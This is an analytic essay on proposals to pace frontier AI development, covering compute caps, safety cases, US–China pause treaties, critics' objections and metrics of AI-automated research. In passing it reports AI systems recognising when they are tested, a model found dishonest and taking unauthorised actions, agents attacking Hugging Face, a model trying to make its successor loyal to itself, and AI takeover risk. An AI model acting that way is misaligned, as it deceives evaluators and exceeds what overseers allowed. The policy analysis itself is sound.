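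The August proposal would address part of this problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results of everything they ran on their safety allocation. A company that used the allocation for capability research would pay for all of the research and share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies would hesitate to use their production code in experiments they had to publish, which could make the safety research less useful. The group would therefore start with a 5 percent minimum, low enough to do little harm even if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the arrangement worked.

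Larsen and Dean propose a 15 percent cap from January 2027. They estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they call "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover". They want governments to use that year to arrange something more durable.

### The objection to safety cases

OpenAI and Amodei would both make developers meet safety requirements at each capability threshold. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that such a rule would be inadequate even with perfect information. Suppose developers had a magic box that showed whether deploying a given model would directly cause harm. A company that slowed down only when the box predicted harm could still discover algorithms that a hostile state then stole. It might also wait until the last moment to slow down and find that it could not do so as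 quickly as expected. And other countries would have more reason to believe a company that had already sacrificed something by slowing down than one that promised to stop later.

Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to approve, so development would probably continue much as before, but with the auditors' approval. Westover says the opposite mistake is also possible, and safety cases could hold developers back so long that an adversary overtakes them.

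The evidence so far supports both sides. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that OpenAI released it anyway. But OpenAI later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found dishonesty and unauthorised actions. A review based on judgement can evidently stop a release when the fault is visible. The earlier release suggests that it may not do so when testers can't tell whether a model is safe, as Westover expects will happen with the most dangerous models.

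Computing power is easier to check than an argument about safety. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can measure it through operations per second, memory and the connections between devices, and that only a few companies have enough of it to matter. The AI Futures Project adds that a cap on computing power treats every company alike. An official could punish one developer by judging its safety case harshly, and nobody could prove bias. An official could still take a bribe to ignore a breach of the cap, but investigators would have records to compare with the rule.

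This advantage is smaller than it first appears, because an auditor can count chip-hours objectively but still has to judge what each job was for. The auditor also needs to know about every chip, since a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every plan for slowing AI shares this weakness, including the developers' own. To enforce a waiting period, an auditor would have to establish that no internal job was running the new model, and that the company wasn't doing the same research through the version it sells to customers. Verified accounts of computing power would therefore be worth having even if governments rejected a cap.

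Amodei prefers his capability thresholds, which would leave careful developers free to continue. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that he gives no values for the thresholds, so we can't tell how much they would slow anyone. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, Amodei also concedes in his September essay that limits on inputs may be "gameable". The article objects that his own proposal has a similar problem, since nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside either. His speed limit and a cap would both need inspectors inside the companies.

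### What a cap would miss

A cap set as a percentage of computing power loosens as a company grows. Suppose the imaginary company cuts capability research from 64 percent of its computing power to 15 percent. If its total computing power triples over the next year, 15 percent of the new total equals 45 percent of the old one, and capability research is back to 70 percent of its original size. After another tripling, it is more than twice the original size. Westover's version avoids this by tying the limit to spending at the end of 2026, allowing either 10 percent of that amount or nothing.

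The cap would slow efficiency gains only indirectly, by limiting the chips that researchers need for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that if computing power grew half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would also grow half as fast. But its model assumes that algorithms can't improve without more computing power for experiments, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. If automated researchers learned to manage with far fewer experiments, the cap would be least effective against such an explosion, which is its supporters' main worry.

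The AI Futures Project acknowledges another weakness of a constant cap, which is that most of the time it gains comes early, when models are still fairly weak. Extra time would be more useful later, when the risk is higher and more capable models could help with safety research. A minimum age for the models that do research instead has little effect at first and a larger one once models are improving quickly.

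A cap also doesn't control how a developer uses the chips it still has. If a company caught its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself, it should withdraw the model, but a cap gives it no reason to. A cap also doesn't reward a company for choosing a safer but more expensive design. For these reasons, the August proposal describes a well-run system of outside risk assessment as the ideal. The group and OpenAI therefore disagree less about the best system than about whether anyone could run it competently in the next year or two.

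Other designs are meant to cover more of these gaps. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* combines a hard cap on all research computing, a progressive tax below that cap, and a limit on single training runs in case a company evades the cap. The hard limits are for dangers that could arise suddenly, such as misalignment, and the tax is for dangers that grow gradually.

An economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives reason to doubt that capability research has to shrink at all. Gan compares taking chips for safety research from customers with taking them from capability work. If catastrophe has a 75 percent probability at full speed, taking chips from customers early on lowers it to 51 percent. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. In Larsen and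 Dean's example, by contrast, about 70 percent of the computing power removed from capability research goes to customers. But Gan's model puts a deadline on every advance in capability, so it can't show what a delay of many years would achieve. It also assumes that more computing power reliably produces useful safety knowledge, which is disputed.

### Why the AI Futures Project wants a deal with China

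Amodei writes that "with the right choices", people can make the risks of AI "very small". The risks are much larger in the AI Futures Project's example of the United States acting alone. There, the chance that AI irreversibly takes over is 75 percent if the country races at full speed, and about 40 percent if it regulates carefully while staying ahead of China. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the group thinks the length of a slowdown matters.

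In reply to Amodei, Lifland writes that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. But the group estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American companies halted. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a similar estimate of 13 to 14 months, assuming China could no longer learn from American models. The United States could therefore slow down alone for about a year before China caught up, and a longer slowdown would need China's agreement.

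Lifland's order of action is as follows:

1. The United States pauses AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious.
2. It tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, on the lines of either of two existing proposals, Plan A and Plan S.
3. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, American companies resume, as slowly as they can without losing, while the government works to slow China down. This is Plan B, and Westover describes it bluntly as sabotage.

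The first step is more urgent than what the group recommended in August, when some members thought aggressive pacing was clearly worth starting at once and others thought it was neutral or slightly good. The threat of Plan B might make China more willing to negotiate, but it could also convince Chinese officials that the pause was a tactic.

Plan A comes from the group's scenario, *AI 2040*. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a joint American and Chinese pause of a couple of years, during which the world keeps using existing models and the economy grows quickly. Both countries would open their AI research to the public and modify data centres so they could run models but not train them. They would also adopt what the group calls mutually assured compute destruction, because chips left over from a failed agreement could otherwise power a very fast takeoff.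 Semafor's columnist admired the optimism but thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale, in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

### What the draft agreement would prohibit

Plan S is stricter and has a treaty text. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published the text in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor runs above 10^22. If a frontier model now requires about 10^27 operations, the ban would begin at roughly a thousandth of that. People could keep using existing models.

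The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect, since better algorithms would weaken a limit on computing operations. This ban is the most intrusive part of the agreement, because a researcher can work on an algorithm without a large data centre.

To enforce the agreement, states would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into registered facilities, track new chips from the factory onwards, and let inspectors verify what the chips were doing. They would rely on interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence services and short-notice inspections to find forbidden research. If a country broke the rules, members could escalate from trade restrictions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. MIRI's researchers believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it when it was written,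 but they acknowledge that the political will did not exist.

Amodei calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable". The argument that it is infeasible is strong against Plan S, which asks rival powers to accept inspections of a technology they regard as decisive, but weaker against a pause in the United States alone. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order such a pause with almost no preparation, since an auditor would only have to confirm that companies were using their chips to serve customers. Amodei also seems less dismissive of a global stop in his September essay. The New Indian Express reports that he set out four levels of cooperation with China, the highest being a full pause.

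Amodei argues that a stop of many years is "undesirable" partly because AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A stop would postpone those cures, and people would die waiting for them. Rodriguez answers that existing models could already transform science and medicine, but this doesn't show that they could do as much as their successors. The case for Plan S therefore depends on the danger being large enough to outweigh that loss.

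### The argument for stopping now

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a company should stop even without an agreement. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he had described Amodei as offering to slow to 50 km/h. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer description, because a 14-day wait for each new model adds less than three months over six generations.

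Häggström's main objection is moral. He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it, so Anthropic shouldn't wait for its rivals before adopting the longer period that Amodei recommends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that Amodei thinks even a short one keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately. This defends the rule as a first step, but doesn't explain why the company couldn't begin with 60 days if it believes the danger is serious.

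Mowshowitz objects to the November essay's underlying theory, which he sums up as safety through operational excellence. He accepts that competence and moderate caution mostly work for today's models, but he does not accept that they will be enough for much more capable ones. He argues that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that a company can set a good example from second place.

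He supports most of Amodei's proposed law but doubts that it would have much force. A company could write mandatory risk assessments that satisfy the rules but reveal little. Tests and audits accomplish nothing unless a bad result has consequences. Companies have also not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. Amodei's outline partly addresses these problems by letting the government block a dangerous model, but officials would still depend on the companies' assessments to know when to act.

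Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar's test is whether an AI is "too powerful for humans to control", which is at least as hard to define as Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

People who fear the same outcome disagree about whether one company should stop alone. The writer Scott Alexander calls this strategy SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and opposes it. According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but is unlikely. He argues that without one, much depends on whether the companies still building AI take alignment seriously, and SURA asks the very people who do to stop or resign. Mowshowitz replies that someone helping to build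 something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that researchers who resign and explain why do get the public's attention.

Alexander's argument is strongest if rivals would continue their research even if one developer stopped, and there is little evidence on whether they would. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than halting research. No leading developer has yet stopped all its capability research to see whether the others would follow.

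## The case against a coordinated slowdown

Other critics reject a coordinated slowdown altogether, for reasons that sometimes conflict. Some think the companies exaggerate the danger. Others take the danger more seriously but worry about China, about companies writing rules in their own favor, or about governments that don't yet know what to require. Answering one of these objections often doesn't answer the others. Better data on the speed of AI research, for example, wouldn't show whether a law protects the companies that helped write it.

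### The danger is overstated

Noah Giansiracusa, the mathematician who doubted that Anthropic's June proposal was sincere, also doubts that there is much to slow down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, he agreed that AI-written code shows the technology is helpful but disputed that it amounts to "a great leap". He expects AI to keep progressing and sees no cause for concern: "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't." Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train".

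Arithmetic supports their doubts. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. Suppose that writing code used to take a fifth of the time needed to build a model, and that choosing problems, waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, and interpreting the results took the rest. If AI makes the coding eight times faster and changes nothing else, building a model takes 82.5 percent as long as before, so progress is only about 1.2 times as fast. Even if coding used to take half the time, the speed-up would be less than twofold. Progress would still depend heavily on the supply of chips and electricity.

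Early in 2026, some of the people most worried about an intelligence explosion agreed that existing AI was speeding up research only modestly. A member of the AI Futures Project, commenting on an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, suggested an overall speed-up of, for example, less than 50 percent. The commenter thought AI could do some parts of the research but not others, and expected a dramatic acceleration only around the time of full automation.

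Amodei replies that progress has been drastically faster since roughly the summer. METR's later estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic partly supports him, but it covers well-specified tasks, so a sceptic can accept it and still doubt that models are getting better at choosing problems.

Amodei's other reason for slowing down doesn't depend on the speed of research, so Giansiracusa's point about code doesn't affect it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face with the abilities they already had, and Amodei thinks every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, since similar but milder ones have occurred across the industry. Someone could think recursive self-improvement is mostly hype and still want developers to fix such behaviour before they train more capable agents.

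Critics also point to the timing of the warnings. Anthropic published its June proposal days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares, and soon after a funding round that valued it at nearly $1 trillion. Tech Trenches makes the same complaint about the November essay, which followed the listing by 11 days, and says the industry has been advertising its own danger since 2019. But the September appeals don't look like a good way to sell shares. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that AI stocks fell that week and that Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own listing. A company can also profit from a true warning, so the timing is a reason to check Anthropic's figures, not to dismiss them.

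### Meta's position: buyers already demand safe models

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded to the September appeals but did not endorse them. According to Clubic's French report *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour themselves, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product and a careless company will fall behind. He compared AI to cars, arguing that declining to sell a faster car until it is safe is very different from giving up on building better cars.

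David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, also points to a legal incentive. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a seriously damaging cyberattack. He thought that after the Hugging Face attack, giving up some power for reliability was simply good business for them.

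These incentives are real, but they work best on products that customers can see. A developer can use a model for its own research for months before selling it, and customers won't see what happens in that time. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began in an internal test. In METR's comparison of company policies, Meta had no threshold for AI research, so Zuckerberg is asking the public to rely on the market during the period when customers have the least information.

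Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's reply that liability is not enough without regulation. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants binding rules because a single company that ignores them could endanger the public. Courts also award damages only after the harm, and they cannot collect more than a company owns.

### Slowing down would hand the lead to China

Donald Trump made the argument about China the day after Amodei's September essay. He said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Speaking at his Doonbeg resort in Ireland, he also called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he described their efforts as a "SICK conspiracy"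 that could let China overtake the United States (The Korea Times, 2026, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*).

The argument that a slowdown would help China is stronger than Trump's slogans. American companies would certainly lose time by slowing down, but nobody knows whether China would slow down too, and Sacks thinks it very unlikely to join a global agreement. Amodei himself estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. The lead may be even smaller, since Chinese models are often cheaper and, by some measures, just as capable. Waiting for official approval of new models could use up that lead. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks points out that US regulators take years to approve new drugs and aircraft, and predicts that "China's gonna win" if AI models have to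 go through a similar process.

Amodei accepts most of the premise. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and according to The Indian Express he does not want American companies to slow down alone while Chinese developers are free to advance. He proposes widening the American lead by keeping the export controls, acting against chip smuggling and stopping Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. A wider lead over the next three to five years could give both countries room to negotiate. They could begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and required tests before release, and perhaps move on to a shared speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

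Amodei fears that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months, but on his timetable an agreement would take three to five years to prepare, too late to prevent this. In the meantime, the plan depends on American companies slowing down by less than their lead. That limit allows for Anthropic's six-week delay, but probably not for the extra year or two that Amodei would like for alignment research.

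"Whoever wins AI, wins" also holds only if the winner controls what it has built. If American companies reach full recursive self-improvement first but can't control their models, the United States will have gained very little. Trump's argument is therefore strongest on the danger of losing to China and weakest on how fast the United States should develop AI while it leads.

People who want to beat China also disagree about chips. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has long opposed export controls, arguing in part that they push Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Amodei needs those controls to make pacing viable. Huang could still be right, but his company has a large stake in the question because the controls would reduce its sales.

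The White House has been more flexible in practice than Trump's remarks suggest. By November, Amodei was praising it for steps to set up an incident hotline with China and encourage further cooperation. These steps show that the administration regards some AI dangers as a shared problem, although a hotline doesn't slow AI development.

### What Chinese officials said

Beijing's reaction in September was mostly about confrontation and global cooperation, though it is often read as a rejection of any slowdown. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, was asked about Amodei's essay, which called for a slowdown and for continued limits on chip sales to China. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The ministry also wanted AI development to be "open and inclusive", according to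 NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*.

An editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times was blunter, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" that appeared to be about global security but was full of provisions for containing China. This is a fair description of part of the essay. Amodei asks China to cooperate on the pace of AI while asking his own government to keep China behind, and a Chinese official could reasonably refuse the first request because of the second.

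Chinese leaders also have fears about AI. The Korea Times reports that Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, published an essay the day after Amodei's. In it, he accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere, and warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political and ideological security and its critical infrastructure. Castillo and Chan write that he has also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. These fears are mainly about what enemies would do with AI, and a government can hold them without worrying that it will lose control of its own models.

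None of this shows whether China would accept a slowdown, because nobody had offered it one without the export controls.

### Rules written with the leading companies would protect them

Since at least October 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve its own interests. He said its lobbying was "based on fear-mongering" and threatened American AI startups. In August 2026 he attacked a plan for a testing body modelled on the one that polices US stockbrokers. He said that Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis both supported the plan, and he called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues.

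Sacks went further in his September post, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. He told them to "go ahead" and to stop pretending that antitrust law, which forbids rivals to agree to restrict output, had to be suspended so they could "form a cartel". Critics who agree with Sacks on little else also object to the companies' request for an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse". A lawsuit already alleges that four developers made an illegal agreement to slow down (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

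The economic case for the charge is that audits, tests and legal advice cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, so they burden small companies most. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that the evaluators may not be independent. It notes that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack and says it takes no money from AI companies, has received funding from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of that foundation now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Neither fact shows that an evaluator has softened a finding, but a bank supervisor with such ties would normally have to step aside.

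After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, made a similar criticism of the government. According to Freedom Bunker, he objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also argued that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep new competitors out.

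Amodei's main reply is that the law would bind only frontier companies. The revenue and spending conditions in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would exempt most smaller ones. This answers the charge for new startups, but it is less convincing for a company behind the frontier that is large enough to threaten Anthropic, because that company would have to meet the same requirements with less revenue. Sacks had such companies in mind when he objected to evaluators policing "competitors who aren't even at the frontier".

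The charge also fits some of Amodei's proposals much better than others. Compulsory testing and auditing could well favour established companies. The waiting period would instead favour followers if it applied only to models significantly more capable than existing ones, because the leader would have to wait while a follower could release a model that caught up. Amodei also asks that companies remain liable for harm and that states be allowed to set stricter rules, which a company seeking protection from competitors would not normally request.

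Sacks's alternative is for the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, to simply slow down. Martin compares the problem with this to the prisoner's dilemma, because neither company wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. If both slowed down, Google could move ahead within months. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick, one of its managers, said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". But Sacks is right that the companies don't need a law to begin slowing down, as Anthropic's delay in November shows.

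### Governments don't yet know what to require

Dean Ball, who signed the employees' letter in July as a member of OpenAI's staff, made a different case earlier in the year. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he takes the danger seriously. In his cautious scenario, noticeably better models arrive every one to two months instead of every three to four. In his most dramatic one, something like superintelligence arrives between a few months and two years after automated research begins in earnest. He considers both possible and thinks the uncertainty itself matters most to policymakers.

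Ball nevertheless opposed imposing safety standards on frontier developers at that point. He doubted that officials could design good ones and thought any attempt would probably make safety and security worse. More capable AI would also change which standards were technically possible and desirable, so rules written too early might require the wrong things. He concluded that the best available option was to trust the companies, though not blindly.

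California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover risks from internal use as well as from released models, but Ball found no way in either law to check whether a company follows its published policy. He compares this to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts in a world without auditors. Within a day of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the campaign group The Midas Project alleged that the company had broken SB 53, and no trusted institution could settle the dispute.

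Ball's remedy is private verification under federal supervision. Independent experts would check whether developers keep their own promises and report their findings to the public and the government. This might not need a new law, since an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that hadn't passed verification. He estimates that audits cost listed companies less than 0.1 percent of revenue on average, but doesn't claim that checking an AI developer would be as cheap. He also admits that the auditors could become too friendly with the industry, or that verification could become box-ticking. He discloses that he advises a verification institute and holds a small stake in an AI insurance startup.

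OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law gives his argument some support. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint explained how it would override state laws in far more detail than it described the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan depends on. Most of what the system needed to work did not yet exist, and OpenAI had left much of it for policymakers to build.

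Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In June he defended compulsory testing, arguing that AI advances quickly while "policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly" (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). A government that waits for good standards before legislating could be years late. Anthropic also proposes letting the government block a dangerous model and enforce that decision with fines that rise for repeated violations. Under Ball's plan, by contrast, a developer could pass its audit by faithfully following a weak safety policy.

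The two men agree on more than this suggests, since embedded evaluators do much of what Ball wanted auditors to do. His objection is strongest against Amodei's capability thresholds and OpenAI's safety demonstrations, because someone has to decide what is safe enough. It is weaker against a waiting period, which only requires someone to define what counts as a new model and track the dates.

### If the feedback loop is strong

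The first argument depends most on the self-improvement loop being weak. If AI is considerably speeding up its own development, then chips and human judgement are not limiting progress in the way sceptics expect, and AI is helping with more than routine work. Zuckerberg's argument would still partly hold, because customers would still avoid dangerous products. But a developer could make more progress between a model's first internal use and its release, so that period would matter much more.

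A strong self-improvement loop would make the argument about China more pressing. If China stays six months behind the United States and AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, American software is twice as efficient as Chinese software. If efficiency doubles every month, the same lag makes American software 64 times as efficient. A country that slowed down alone would therefore risk far more than it does now. But faster progress would also increase the danger of losing control of AI, so a strong loop is an argument against slowing down alone, and it supports a coordinated slowdown more than it supports racing.

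The charge of regulatory capture hardly depends on recursive self-improvement. Legislators can write a bad law whether AI improves quickly or slowly. If it improves quickly, though, a company protected by such a law would control something far more valuable, and Le Pogam's question about who oversees the officials would become more urgent. But these are objections to particular rules and institutions, and legislators could address many of them with independently funded evaluators, limits on officials' powers and lighter duties for companies behind the frontier.

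A rapid acceleration in AI research would both strengthen and weaken Ball's argument. Officials would find it even harder to write standards that stayed useful for more than a few months, but waiting for better ones would do more harm. His auditors would be valuable from the start because they could tell the public what was happening inside the companies. If they found a developer breaking its own rules during the acceleration, they could publish a report and the developer might lose its insurance, but the research could continue in the meantime.

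## Is AI research speeding itself up, and can it be measured?

A trigger needs a quantity that people can measure consistently and that rises only because AI is improving AI. Developers have published several candidates, but none yet meets both conditions. *When AI Builds AI*, by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that existing evidence is insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research. It adds that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies volunteer.

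### Code and staff estimates

The simplest candidate measure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic put its share at more than 80 percent in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This counts only lines that the company merged into its production code and could attribute to Claude. Its leaders have also said 90 percent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

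A high share of AI-written code doesn't mean that research has sped up to match. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Some of the extra code is useful, but nobody would have written it without AI. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic probably wouldn't have spent four years of an engineer's time on those errors, so it didn't gain four years of progress. The share also can't exceed 100 percent, so it will barely move during the last stages of automation.

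Another approach is to survey staff. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model, compared with no AI at all. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extras like the 800 fixes. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

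People find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's own research on how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys on this question. Cunningham and colleagues note that technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, while a 2025 study of experienced open-source developers found that AI had made them less productive. Models have improved greatly since that study, but it is still a good reason to measure output directly. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI developers to run randomised trials in which some researchers get a more capable model and others don't.

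### Tests on fixed tasks

Anthropic gives every new model the same optimisation test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without failing a set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

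This test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and Anthropic can repeat it exactly. But the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so Anthropic warns against treating the gain as a speed-up in real training. Code that engineers have already tuned for a large training run leaves much less room for improvement. The score will also level off once models have found most of the available savings, even if they keep getting better at research.

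Another test measured judgement, the part of research that people still mostly do. Anthropic found 129 moments in real working sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models only the work before the detour and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It chose the model's step 51 percent of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview.

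These percentages don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had done badly. On another 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 percent of the time. If a tenth of all decisions were detours and the rest were strong choices, a model with those two success rates would do better than the researcher about 24 percent of the time. The improvement between models is more informative, but with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. Claude was also the judge, and it may be biased towards suggestions that resemble its own.

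In Anthropic's April experiment, agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The score measured how far a method closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But much of AI research has no such score to aim for.

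### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its research and development Claude carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

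Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none of the work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. At any one time, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform.

The index is the most direct measure so far of how far people have withdrawn from the research, and it could be a leading indicator if it rises before progress speeds up. But the line between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely somebody supervises, so a team that starts checking Claude's work less often could move a task from one level to the next without any change in the model. The share could also rise without much effect on progress if Claude took over tasks that had never slowed the research. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its key metrics. They could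 at least check whether the company applies the levels consistently.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents' working time. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its staff worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at public prices, and the top tenth by usage more than $7,000.

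eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents and not how many researchers they could replace. Running time is also an odd measure of contribution. An agent that goes round in circles all night adds to the total, while a better model that finishes the same job in half the time reduces it.

OpenAI published other signs of change. In August its researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown. Researchers were asking fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one support team had stopped holding office hours because so few people came. Agents also succeeded at more of the tasks researchers gave them, though they still often needed help. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures.

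Anthropic rates work by how closely people supervise it, while OpenAI adds up agents' hours, so nobody can tell from these figures which company is further along. An industry-wide trigger would require both companies to measure progress the same way.

### Why time horizons stopped being readable

METR's time horizon is a measure that outsiders can apply to any developer's models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then tests models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. The horizon had been doubling about every seven months, but more recently it has doubled every four.

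In 2026 the best models became too capable for METR's test. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, was "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Estimating a horizon requires plenty of tasks that the model fails, and METR didn't have enough long ones.

Longer tasks are expensive to make because an expert has to do each one first to establish its length. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow from 16 hours to 128 hours, or more than three working weeks, within a year. METR would then have to pay experts to spend weeks on a single task.

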